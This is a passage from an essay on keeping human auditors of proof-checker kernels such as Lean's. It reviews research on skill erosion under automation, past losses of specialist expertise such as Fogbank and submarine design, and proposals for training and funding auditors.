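Unlike colonoscopy and flying, the next case, from accounting, involves desk work. It concerns fixed assets, the machines, buildings and vehicles that a business keeps for years. Suppose a business buys a machine for €10,000 and expects it to last five years. Its accounts might charge €2,000 a year for wear. The tax rules might instead let it deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year, which is €2,500 in the first year and €1,875 in the second. After two years the machine is worth €6,000 in the accounts and €5,625 for tax. An accountant has to keep both records for every asset and adjust them whenever the business sells or replaces one.

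Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm whose software had done accounting work for years. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the firm removed it during a major reorganisation and replaced it with a less automated system. The accountants then found they couldn't do the work. RealKM (2024) reports that the firm learned of the problem only when a client found errors in its reports. The firm had to pay the software's supplier to correct the errors, and the accountants had to relearn the work.

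One interviewee said that people whose work is automated never get round to thinking about "the deep origin of things". Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who rely more on the software pay less attention to what it is doing, and do less to maintain their own competence or check its output. They then understand less and have to rely on it more. Managers don't notice, because the reports keep arriving and look fine. An earlier paper by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, apparently about the same firm, describes the software as seemingly effective, so nobody had an obvious reason to worry before the firm stopped using it.

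The researchers studied only one firm, and they chose it because the skill had already gone. The case shows that a whole team can lose a skill without knowing, but not how often that happens. Nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived. They had to relearn the work, which suggests their skills had decayed, but some of them may have joined later and never learned it. The researchers' term "skill erosion" covers both losing knowledge and being held back from developing it.

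### Learning with an AI at hand

Two randomised trials test more directly whether automation keeps people from acquiring skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study for Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 programmers a set of tasks in Trio, a Python library they had never used. Trio helps a program do several things at once. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the correct code, while the others had only the instructions and the web. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

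The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code goes wrong. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to debug.

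Among the programmers who used AI, quiz scores varied with how they used it. Those who handed the whole task to the assistant tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain its code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the better ones may have asked better questions, and each of these groups had only a few people. They also took the quiz right after about an hour of learning, so the results aren't evidence of what people would know after a year of such work.

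The other trial, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, was much larger, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher went over a mathematical topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam with no help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, and others had one of two tutors based on GPT-4. The first worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would answer any question. The researchers gave the second the correct solutions and common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

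Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than pupils with only books, and those with the hinting tutor did 127% better. On the exam, the chatbot group did 17% worse than the books-only group. The hinting tutor removed nearly all of this harm, but its pupils did no better on the exam than the books-only group. Yet the chatbot group didn't think they had done worse on the exam, and the tutor group thought they had done better.

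Both trials randomised people and tested them without AI, so they are stronger evidence than any of the studies of skill decay. They show that an AI that supplies answers can stop beginners from learning what the exercise was meant to teach. But GPT-4 often made mistakes on the pupils' exercises, so a better model might have taught them more, or led them to copy more.

### What carries over to checker auditing

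Nobody has run a study like these on people who audit proof checkers, so the relevance of these findings depends largely on how similar the work is. Auditors read and write about an abstract object that doesn't change while they examine it, and they usually have days or weeks to do so. Serious audits are rare, and most auditors learned to do them by building or maintaining a checker.

| Evidence | What it shares with checker auditing | What is different |
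|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | People may wait for an AI to point out what is suspicious | Doctors scan a moving image, many times a week |
| Pilots' hand-flying | Almost nothing | A physical skill, learned by repetition |
| Pilots' navigation and fault-finding | Keeping the state of a system in mind, and tracing a wrong reading to its cause | Seconds or minutes to act |
| Accounting | Detailed rules applied at a desk, and errors that are easy to overlook | Routine work, with clients who read the results |
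| Programming trial | Understanding and debugging unfamiliar code | An hour of learning, not years |
| School trial | Solving mathematical problems | Teenagers in compulsory lessons |

Auditors don't work under time pressure, so forgetting details is much less serious for them than for pilots. Bainbridge ended her paper by remarking that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", and most of her worries concern operators who have to act at once. A pilot who has forgotten a procedure may crash, while an auditor who has forgotten how Lean handles universes can spend the morning reading about them. Losing the sense of which behaviour deserves a closer look would be worse. All 16 pilots faced with the altimeter problem noticed that something was odd, but five didn't go on to compare instruments. An auditor might similarly see a kernel do something strange and accept the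 first explanation.

For skills to decay, automation must also take away practice that experts used to get, and automating proofs takes little practice away from auditors. Someone who wrote Lean proofs by hand in 2020 was not examining the kernel. People like Carneiro and Breitner got their practice from writing and fixing checkers, and the bugs that AI found in the summer of 2026 probably gave them more practice than they had had in years. Their skills are at risk only if AI also takes over diagnosis and repair, while people approve the results. The accountants were in much the same position, approving reports they could no longer have produced.

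The accounting firm found out about its skill loss because a client read its reports. Nobody can check a clean audit report on a kernel just by reading it, so auditors whose skills had faded could keep issuing such reports for years without anyone, including themselves, having a reason to doubt them. The firm also had a supplier who could still do the work and correct its mistakes. The nearest equivalent for a kernel is its developers, who may be the same people whose skills are in question.

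The evidence better supports the worry that people will fail to acquire skills than the worry that they will lose skills they have. The programming trial is the study closest to how people learn about checkers, because it involved people with general experience working on unfamiliar code that an AI could write for them. The largest gap was in debugging, the part of the work closest to auditing. A newcomer who has AI write a checker and keeps prompting until the checker passes the Lean Kernel Arena's tests is doing what the weakest learners in that trial did. The Turkish pupils' mistaken confidence is also relevant, because a perfect score on the Arena would naturally make people think they understood kernels.

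But the trial was short, and people who write checkers for pleasure are unlike pupils in a compulsory lesson. Many of them want to know how a checker works and will ask the AI to explain it, as the better learners did. They can also keep practising for years. So the evidence supports the prediction that beginners who use AI to avoid working out why a checker fails will not become auditors, however many checkers they produce, but it doesn't show how many beginners will use AI that way.

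Auditors who have kept all their skills can still be misled by an AI. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI's suggestion was wrong, and one in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in using AI. These doctors deferred to the AI although they had learned the relevant skills and kept them. Auditors who read an AI's report before looking at the kernel themselves may do the same, and the reduced eye movements in colonoscopy suggest that they may also search less widely. This part of the medical evidence is the most likely to apply to auditors, who can avoid much of the problem by searching the kernel before they read the report.

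None of these studies lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's prediction about later generations. The Japanese study ran for three years and left out beginners, and the two learning trials ended within weeks. If automation is keeping people from becoming auditors, the effect could stay hidden while people who learned without AI are still working.

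## How other fields lost or kept small groups of experts

If the people who can audit proof checkers disappeared, someone would presumably notice eventually and train replacements. The fifth premise of the argument for keeping auditors is that replacing them would take a long time. Nobody has yet had to rebuild expertise in proof checkers, but other small groups have lost or nearly lost hard-won skills.

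### Designing nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that we could, in a sense, uninvent the atomic bomb, contrary to what people often say. Designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which they define as knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). If today's designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who wanted a bomb later would have the physics textbooks but would need to repeat much of the original effort.

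The two sociologists interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes a group about as small as the one that can audit proof checkers, with "about fifty good designers" in the country in the late 1980s. A new physicist needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but these left out some of the physics, and a prediction within 25% of the measured result counted as "pretty good". Designers therefore had to know which parts of a program to trust. One of them tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

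The designers had a reason to stress how irreplaceable they were, since some of their testimony, as MacKenzie acknowledges, was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests. Attempts to copy the American bomb provide less biased evidence. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The project's leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that his team had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". Britain also began by trying to copy the American bomb, which several British scientists had worked on. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the British too took longer than the Americans had.

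These figures exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, because the Soviets also had to build an industry to produce plutonium. MacKenzie also notes that every country's first bomb test seems to have worked, which counts against his view. Livermore's staff could read everything Los Alamos had written and their first tests still failed, but they had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs. Livermore had its first success in 1955, two and a half years after it opened. A written description evidently saved newcomers less time than one would expect, but the Soviets succeeded without anyone who had built a bomb before.

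### Fogbank

The United States later had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material that a plant in Tennessee had produced in the 1980s. The material is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, which the country began a programme to refurbish in 2000. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The NNSA had also dismantled the production facilities, apart from a small pilot plant.

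The NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough for two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But it dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency had warned in its own review of an earlier refurbishment that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. It then moved money from the pilot plant to other programmes, and the new plant opened about a year late.

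In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, which delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts the explanation that Los Alamos published in 2009. Engineers had reconstructed the process from old records, and it produced Fogbank purer than the original. But the warhead needed one of the old impurities, so they had to change the process to put it back.

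It isn't clear whether the original workers knew that the impurity mattered. If they didn't, interviewing them before they retired wouldn't have helped. But a plant that had carried on with the old process would have kept adding the impurity, so continuous work can preserve a method even when nobody knows why it works.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, about 2% of the programme's estimated $3.1 billion. Of that $69 million, $22 million went on fixing Fogbank, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready, including its technicians' skills.

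People disagree about how much lost expertise was to blame. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads GAO's findings as evidence of terrible management, not of missing skill. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that the agency only had to give the problem some emphasis. GAO observes that the plant opened a year late, which almost exactly matches the programme's delay. But bad management and lost knowledge made each other worse. Experienced staff wouldn't have needed two years of practice, so the late opening would have done less damage. The NNSA did eventually succeed, and in a statement that the Center reproduces, it called the new Fogbank at least as good as the old.

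### Keeping submarine designers at work

Britain ordered its first Astute-class nuclear submarines in 1997, after several years in which its shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had little new design work and lost many of its designers. By 2009 the programme was nearly five years late and about £1.35 billion over budget, and the American shipbuilder Electric Boat had to send experienced designers to help. Lost skill contributed to these problems, but the government had also handed more responsibility to the contractor, and staff at the yard were learning to use new design software. It is unclear how much of the delay a full team of designers would have prevented.

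While Britain was still struggling with its Astute submarine programme, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) advised it to keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen through future lulls. Then, for the first time since the nuclear submarine was invented, the US Navy had no new submarine design under way or about to start. It asked the research organisation RAND how many designers it should keep.

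In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) modelled whether the two shipyards able to design these submarines should keep their design staff during a gap in work or let them go. They assumed that the next design would start in 2014, take 15 years and require about 35 million hours of work. A yard that let its staff go would save their wages during the gap but would later have to recruit and train replacements, who would work more slowly at first. Electric Boat, one of the two yards, would then need about three more years to finish the design. The table compares the options.

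| Policy | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Let the staff shrink, then rebuild | The most expensive option | The most expensive option |
| Keep a core through the gap | 800 people; 10% cheaper | 1,050 people; 36% cheaper |
| Start in 2009 and spread the design over 20 years | A further 17% cheaper | A further 22% cheaper |

Keeping people was therefore cheaper than replacing them, and giving them real work cut the cost further. But the yards supplied the data on training and productivity, and they stood to gain from a finding that the Navy should pay to keep their staff. The savings also varied widely with the assumptions. If the next design started in 2009 and needed less work than the last one, keeping a core of staff at Electric Boat might save nothing.

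The model couldn't determine what work the extra people would do. They could improve the existing submarine or design new ones that the Navy might never build, but RAND doubted that this would maintain their skills as well as a real project would, or keep them from leaving. About 10% of the technical skills took ten years on the job to learn. Some, such as making a submarine quiet, had no equivalent in other industries, so a yard that lost people with those skills couldn't hire replacements from those industries. RAND therefore wanted the core to include people from every skill group, who could teach new recruits.

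In late 2008, Electric Boat began designing a missile compartment for the next generation of American and British submarines. This prevented a long gap in design work, so nobody found out whether RAND's three-year estimate was right.

A submarine takes thousands of people to design, while one person can write a proof checker, so submarine staffing is a poor guide to how many auditors to keep. The difficulty of finding real work for experts is more relevant. If a kernel rarely changed, or if AI maintained it, its experts would lack real work, as submarine designers do between submarines.

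### The people who understand the simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups is a closer parallel to proof checking than warheads or submarines are, because its experts produced an argument. About a hundred mathematicians proved the theorem, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in hundreds of papers totalling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But one part, about a class of groups called "quasithin", depended on a long manuscript that its author never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages.

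A proof that mathematicians were already using had a gap that stayed open for 21 years. Specialists knew about the gap, and two of them could still repair it, but after another 20 years there might have been nobody left who could.

Gorenstein had meanwhile started a second-generation proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. They wanted to collect the whole argument in one place, and make it more uniform and much shorter, while people who understood it were still alive. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. Lyons and Solomon carried on, and a younger mathematician, Inna Capdeboscq, joined them. By 2023 they had published ten volumes and still weren't finished.

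The authors have spent about 40 years writing the proof down properly, even though they already understood it and had all the original papers. They had few young colleagues to share the work, because most students had little interest in a field whose main problem was solved. By the time a group of experts realises that it should write everything down, it may not have enough people left to do so quickly.

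Axiom's AI has now written a proof that a computer can check. The proof records every inference, so a gap like the quasithin one can't go unnoticed in an unfinished manuscript. A reader can pick any lemma and trace what it depends on, or weaken a hypothesis and see which steps fail. If the formal statement is right, we will still have good reason to believe the theorem after everyone who worked on the original proof has died.

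The formal proof doesn't preserve the experts' judgement. It doesn't record which approaches failed, or which parts they think are clumsy and could be shorter. Someone adapting the argument to a related problem needs to know why it takes the route it does, and a list of inferences doesn't explain this. The formal proof also depends on definitions that, according to Xena, nobody was known to have checked carefully. An AI might be able to write a good explanation of the proof, but the explanation should be judged by whether a student who learned from it could prove something new.

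The formal proof could also make the human knowledge disappear faster. One reason to write a second-generation proof was to remove doubts about the first, which Axiom has mostly done. The remaining reason is to understand the theorem, and that may attract fewer students and less money.

Verified checkers have the same strengths and weaknesses. The theorem about con-leche will outlast Breitner and everyone else who understands it, but their successors won't learn from it how to write or judge a new one if Lean's logic changes.

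### Skills that people could do without

By the time the NNSA relearned how to make Fogbank, it had lost another skill, though this loss turned out not to matter. The agency was refurbishing the B61, a bomb dropped from aircraft, and wanted to reuse a plastic that it no longer manufactured. Tests showed that the old plastic didn't work properly under certain conditions. The agency tried to develop a better one but failed, and the attempt added $11 million to the programme's cost.

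GAO found that the agency had been testing the bomb against a requirement from the 1960s. The military no longer used the bomb in the conditions that requirement covered, but the requirement wasn't changed until March 2006. After that, the old plastic was good enough. The NNSA still needed more of it and found some inside other B61 bombs that it was taking apart, so nobody had to learn how to make the plastic again.

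The agency was lucky to have a stock of old bombs, and even luckier that the government had cut the number it needed to refurbish by about two-thirds. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that every lost skill needs replacing. If people had asked earlier what the plastic was for, they could have saved years of work. Similarly, someone worried about losing people who can read every line of Lean's kernel should first ask how much of that reading a verified checker makes unnecessary.

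Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore ran in the 1960s to find out whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon from public information. The laboratory chose three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and gave them no access to classified information. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had designed a plutonium bomb that Livermore's experts judged credible.

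The experiment contradicts MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it seems to, because the physicists only had to produce a design on paper. Nobody built it, so they never faced the problems with explosives, detonators and manufacturing that held up Khariton's team. They also knew that such a bomb was possible, as did everyone after 1945. The experiment shows that capable outsiders can quickly recover a good deal of theoretical design knowledge from documents. The Soviet case and Fogbank mostly show how hard it is to recover knowledge of how to make things.

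Auditing a proof checker is much more like designing a bomb on paper than manufacturing one, because an auditor doesn't need to cast explosives or get the purity of a material right. The Nth Country Experiment is probably the better guide to how fast a clever newcomer could learn. However, its physicists had to produce only one working design, while an auditor has to judge whether any fault remains.

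### What made the difference

The table compares the cases. It leaves out costs that nobody can separate from those of a much larger programme.

| Case | Written records | Contact with earlier experts | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | A detailed description | None | The government's top priority | Four years, including building an industry |
| Fogbank | Few | Almost none | A navy waiting for warheads | Eight years; $69 million over budget |
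| Astute submarines | Designs of earlier classes | Some, plus American help | A navy waiting for submarines | Nearly five years late, for several reasons |
| US submarines | Extensive | Continuous | Enough to start the next design early | The skill survived |
| Simple groups | Thousands of pages, with a gap | A few younger colleagues | Weak after 1983 | 21 years to fill the gap; second proof unfinished |
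| B61 plastic | – | – | Disappeared with the old requirement | No recovery needed |
| Nth Country Experiment | Public physics only | None | An experiment | About three person-years for a paper design |

Good records helped but didn't guarantee a quick recovery. The Soviets had an excellent description and still needed four years. Demand seems to have mattered more. Fogbank expertise disappeared because nobody needed any Fogbank for a decade, and it came back once the Navy needed some. The mathematicians had better records than the NNSA, but they had no customer like the Navy to pay for finishing the second proof sooner.

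All of these cases involve years of work, which supports the fifth premise, but they are a biased sample. The loss of a skill is more likely to be investigated and written about if it causes a scandal than if someone relearns the skill in a month from an old manual. The typical lost skill is therefore probably easier to recover than the ability to make Fogbank was.

### Rebuilding a group of auditors

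Someone who had to relearn how to audit Lean's kernel would start with far better records than the NNSA had for Fogbank, since the kernel's code and its history are public. The Fogbank records left out an impurity that turned out to be essential. A kernel's code specifies everything the kernel does except what the compiler and the machine add.

Someone learning to audit a proof checker can also experiment freely. An auditor can stop a kernel at any step and look at what it is doing. A student could download the version of Lean from before the Collatz repair, try to find the fault, and compare notes with the people who found it. Weapons designers had to wait years for that kind of experience, and each nuclear test destroyed the device they were studying. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the data from a test were only the sum of everything that had happened, so several models might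 explain the same result.

AI should also help. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that lets weapons researchers search more than two million old documents. The laboratory calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue its eight decades of records by hand. Most of the people who wrote those records have left. Staff at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, now closed, documented in detail how they made the plutonium cores of thousands of weapons, and Los Alamos now uses their records when making decisions about producing new cores.

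Terrier answers with passages from documents, so it can't supply anything that nobody wrote down. The head of the division that keeps the laboratory's records still stresses mentoring, for lessons "that can't be found in manuals or databases". An AI tutor for proof checkers could do more than Terrier, because it can reason about the checker's code. If a student asks why the kernel makes a certain check, the tutor can remove the check and try to build a proof of False. It can probably reconstruct many reasons the original developers forgot to record.

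With this help, a programmer who already knew type theory might learn to audit a kernel in one to three years, compared with five to ten for a weapons designer. That is only a guess, and it assumes that universities still teach type theory and that somebody can tell when the student is ready. Rebuilding the whole group would take longer if nobody had been trained in the neighbouring subjects either.

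There are two reasons to be less optimistic. First, people may not notice that they need to start rebuilding expertise. The NNSA knew it had a problem because the new Fogbank failed its tests, and a missing submarine is easy to notice. If a kernel had no auditors, there would be no such warning until a soundness bug had done some damage. Second, mathematicians may have nothing they can safely use in the meantime. The Navy could keep using its old warheads while it waited for Fogbank, but mathematicians could rely on other checkers for a few years only if they knew which ones to trust.

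The other reason is that new auditors who learned everything from AI models could easily pick up the models' habits, including their blind spots. There would be as many auditors as before, but they might all miss the same bugs as the AI.

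## Proposals for training and funding auditors

The sixth premise of the argument for keeping auditors is that doing so would cost an acceptable amount. Nobody seems to have published a plan for training people to audit proof checkers, or an estimate of what it would cost. But in the autumn of 2026 several mathematicians made detailed proposals for training mathematicians in general, and donors have put tens of millions of dollars into Lean over the past five years. The mathematicians had other students in mind, so applying their proposals to auditors is an inference.

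### What a beginner can already use

Most of the teaching material already exists. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) dates the first university course using Lean to January 2015, at Carnegie Mellon, and counted more than 50 such courses by May 2025. Most of them presumably use Lean to teach mathematics, logic or programming, which prepares students to audit statements but gives them little reason to examine the kernel. Courses on type theory cover the rules that a kernel implements, but they usually don't ask students to find the error in a program that implements those rules incorrectly.

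Anyone who wants to go further can read Bailey's guide to type checking in Lean, write a checker, and run it against the Lean Kernel Arena's tests. This takes only time, and the student has to make many of the decisions where kernel developers go wrong, such as what to do when the checker can't determine whether something is a proposition. But a student can let an AI write the checker. Even a student who does all the work and passes all 247 tests has shown only that their own program handles cases other people thought of. An auditor has to find unknown faults in somebody else's program, and no course or exam seems to test that ability.

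### Working with AI and without it

In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) proposes that graduate students alternate between an "independent mode", in which they work without AI, and an "augmented mode", in which they use it freely. The choice depends on what a task is supposed to teach. Koberda calls offloading premature when a student gives a machine a task that would have built a skill the student needs, and productive when it removes drudgery without that loss. He admits that the boundary between the two will differ between people and that finding it will take evidence and years of experience.

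When a student is learning to write a checker, some of the work seems easy to divide between the student and an AI. The AI can write the code that reads the export file and prints error messages, because writing it teaches a student little about soundness. The student should write the code for inductive types and for testing equality, which contained two of the bugs of 2026. When a test fails, the student should find out why before asking an AI, because the programmers with AI help in Anthropic's trial trailed those without it most in debugging.

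Koberda also discussed training with Alex Kontorovich, who co-led the 2025 Lean workshop. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), Kontorovich compares AI to a forklift, which is sensible for loading a truck but not for lifting weights at the gym. Koberda suggests trying to reconstruct an argument without help a few days after an AI has helped you understand it. A trainee auditor could do this with the Collatz bug by writing out the bad definition from memory and explaining which check now stops it.

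Kontorovich and Koberda both think a written thesis has lost most of its value as evidence that its author understands it. Kontorovich expects universities to hire people who can explain deep mathematics aloud and answer hard questions about it. Koberda wants examiners at a thesis defence to change a hypothesis and ask what fails. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), David Glickenstein suggests giving students a failed argument to diagnose and repair, which is the closest of these ideas to an auditor's work. An examiner could also delete one check from a proof checker's kernel and ask the student what false proof the kernel would now accept.

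Koberda warns that personality, language and disability affect how people perform in oral exams, and so wants examiners to use other evidence too. VnExpress' *AI rise in classroom pushes professors back to old-style oral exams* cites a teacher who says that examining a whole class can also take up to 20 hours. Neither drawback is serious for auditors, because there would be few of them to examine, and a nervous trainee who thinks a missing check matters can settle the question by producing a proof of False.

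In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) also want more oral exams and propose a kind of research lab for students. They explain how the lab would work in a shorter version for the blog Proofs and Prompts. The group discusses a problem and takes notes before the lecturer in charge asks an AI to respond to the notes. The students then divide up the response and check it. Auditors would benefit from this order, because people who see an AI's suggestions first may search less widely. Lab members could write down what they suspect is wrong with a kernel before they ask the AI.

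### Would auditors survive without special support?

Even if AI can do all of mathematics alone and nobody outside the universities will fund human research, Kontorovich expects there will still be mathematicians. He argues that students will keep paying for human teachers because people who can think deeply have richer lives, mathematics is one of the best ways to learn how, and most people would rather learn from a person than from a screen. Koberda fears that too many universities will close or shrink their departments before the consequences become clear, and that a mathematical culture, once broken, might never recover. Kontorovich replies that universities won't all make the same mistake at once.

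His argument works less well for auditors. People who study mathematics get the richer life themselves, while the benefit of finding a fault in a kernel goes to everyone who uses it, whether or not they paid for the search. Some people do write checkers for fun, so the skill wouldn't vanish entirely. But Kontorovich relies on many universities deciding independently, and auditors are a few dozen people with one especially important employer, so a single bad decision could do a lot of damage.

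Etingof and Gerovitch make a better case for such funding. They describe mathematicians as an "intellectual reserve" that society should maintain as it maintains fire departments, and they say such expertise lasts only if people keep using it. The comparison suits auditors particularly well because, like firefighters, they are worth funding even in a year when they are rarely needed, but they have to keep training.

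In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that we should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not unsolved problems. He objects to keeping AI away from certain problems so that people can enjoy solving them, and compares this to cancer researchers turning down a quick cure because they value the experience of running experiments. By the same reasoning, it would be absurd to leave a soundness bug in Lean so that a student training as an auditor could find it.

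If AI finds all the real bugs, auditors will have to practise on artificial ones. RAND doubted that submarine designers would keep their skills through similar practice, designing boats nobody meant to build. Maintainers could instead fix every real bug immediately but withhold the explanation from a few auditors. These auditors would get the old kernel and the proof of False, then diagnose the fault and propose a repair before reading anyone else's. This would let them practise on real faults without making users less safe.

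Some mathematicians already assume that people will be responsible for correctness. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a draft for discussion, Brune and van Erven (2026) write that this responsibility "has to *remain human*". A mathematician can accept a proof of 17 million lines only if somebody can vouch for the checker.

### Practising on planted faults

Koberda points out that airlines still rely on highly trained pilots although autopilots do much of the flying. American regulators require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days and to take regular tests in simulators. Since 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration has also urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Nobody is known to have tried anything similar with auditors, so the regime below is only a suggestion.

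Twice a year, each auditor and trainee would receive a private copy of a kernel in which an examiner had planted zero to five faults. They would search it for three days without AI, hand in what they found, and then search for two more days with any AI they liked. For each fault they would have to supply a proof of False, an explanation of the cause and a repair. The examiner would then attack the repair with a variant of the original exploit, because several repairs in 2026 turned out to be incomplete.

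Some copies should contain no planted faults. Otherwise auditors would always know there was a fault to find, and would never practise deciding when they had searched thoroughly enough to stop. Any fault they found in one of these copies would be real, and finding it would justify the cost of the test.

The faults also have to vary, or practice may not help auditors, just as practice with instrument failures didn't seem to help the airline pilots. An examiner could create realistic faults by undoing real repairs, but auditors will have read about the famous faults. Moving a fault to a different program would be better, for example by removing from nanoda a check that Rocq's kernel once lacked. AI could plant many more faults, but they might tend to be the kinds that AI also finds easily.

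Higher scores on these tests wouldn't prove much, since people get better at any test they take repeatedly. A trial would be more convincing. Suppose half of a group of 15 trainees do monthly drills for a year while the rest spend the same time on ordinary programming. Everyone then searches an unfamiliar checker for faults planted by someone who had no part in the drills. If the share of faults that people find typically varies by 15 percentage points from person to person, the standard error of the difference between groups of seven and eight is

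15 × √(1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 7.8 points.

The drills would have to raise the share by about 17 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a smaller benefit would take data on trainees from several years.

Running AI models on the same copies would show whether people find faults that the models miss, which matters even more to a funder. Paying people to search would be worthwhile if they kept finding such faults, but there would be little point if they never did. Even then, auditors might still be useful for judging repairs and reading the theorems about verified checkers.

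### Who pays now

Lean depends on a few large donors. The biggest known gifts to the Lean FRO before this year were $5 million each from Simons Foundation International and Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets. Gerko gave another $5 million to the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library. Tom Kalil, the head of Renaissance Philanthropy, says in the charity's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko* that the money will support tools and models that can lead to mathematical breakthroughs.

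In July 2026 Amazon announced the largest donation in the Lean FRO's history, which must therefore be more than $5 million. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* describes the support as "substantial, long-term" but gives no figure. Two Amazon executives told the magazine they want an outside organisation to develop Lean because people find a proof easier to trust if they can evaluate the tools behind it, and because customers, auditors and regulators can inspect software that a community governs. Auditors need to be allowed to inspect a kernel, but they also need funding to do the work.

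Other money goes to research. The AI for Math Fund, which XTX Markets supports, awards grants of up to $1 million for up to two years, according to *Announcement AI for Math Fund*. Georgia Tech describes a grant to connect Lean to Macaulay2, a program for algebra. According to MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*, another grant went to two researchers who want to advance automated theorem proving.

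Governments fund related work. America's National Science Foundation launched an institute for computer-aided reasoning in September 2025 (Avigad, *The Future of Mathematics*, 2026). The defence research agency DARPA aims to speed up mathematics with AI through its programme expMath, or Exponentiating Mathematics (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million in 2024 for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, which would be only as reliable as the programs that check them.

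The table gives the sums and dates. A dash means unknown.

| Payer and recipient | Sum | Start and length | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation International to the Lean FRO | $5 million | 2023 | Simons Foundation |
| Gerko to the Lean FRO | $5 million | July 2025, for three years | Lean FRO |
| Gerko to the Mathlib Initiative | $5 million | July 2025 | Lean FRO |
| Amazon to the Lean FRO | Over $5 million | July 2026, "long-term" | Computer Weekly |
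| AI for Math Fund to research projects | Up to $1 million each | Up to two years each | Georgia Tech |
| National Science Foundation to its institute | – | September 2025 | Avigad |
| DARPA's expMath | – | – | – |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024 | – |

None of these funders is known to pay specifically for checker audits. The Lean FRO comes closest. After the July bugs, de Moura said it was supporting experts who could find more of them, and in its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 it promises to keep supporting people who develop new external kernels. The roadmap doesn't include plans to train auditors. It also covers only six months, because the FRO decided that its field was changing too fast to plan a year ahead. Planning that way is sensible for software, but trainee auditors need to know what support they will have over the next few years.

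Several of these arrangements could end at about the same time. Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) gives the organisation five years, which end in mid-2028. Gerko's three-year grant also runs out then, and the foundation due to replace Lean FRO will need its own funding.

In October 2026 the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the sum combines money and other resources from the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic. The effort will help researchers assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. Many of those results depend on a proof checker, so someone could reasonably apply for money to audit one, though the announcement seems to be about reviewing the mathematics.

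### What it might cost

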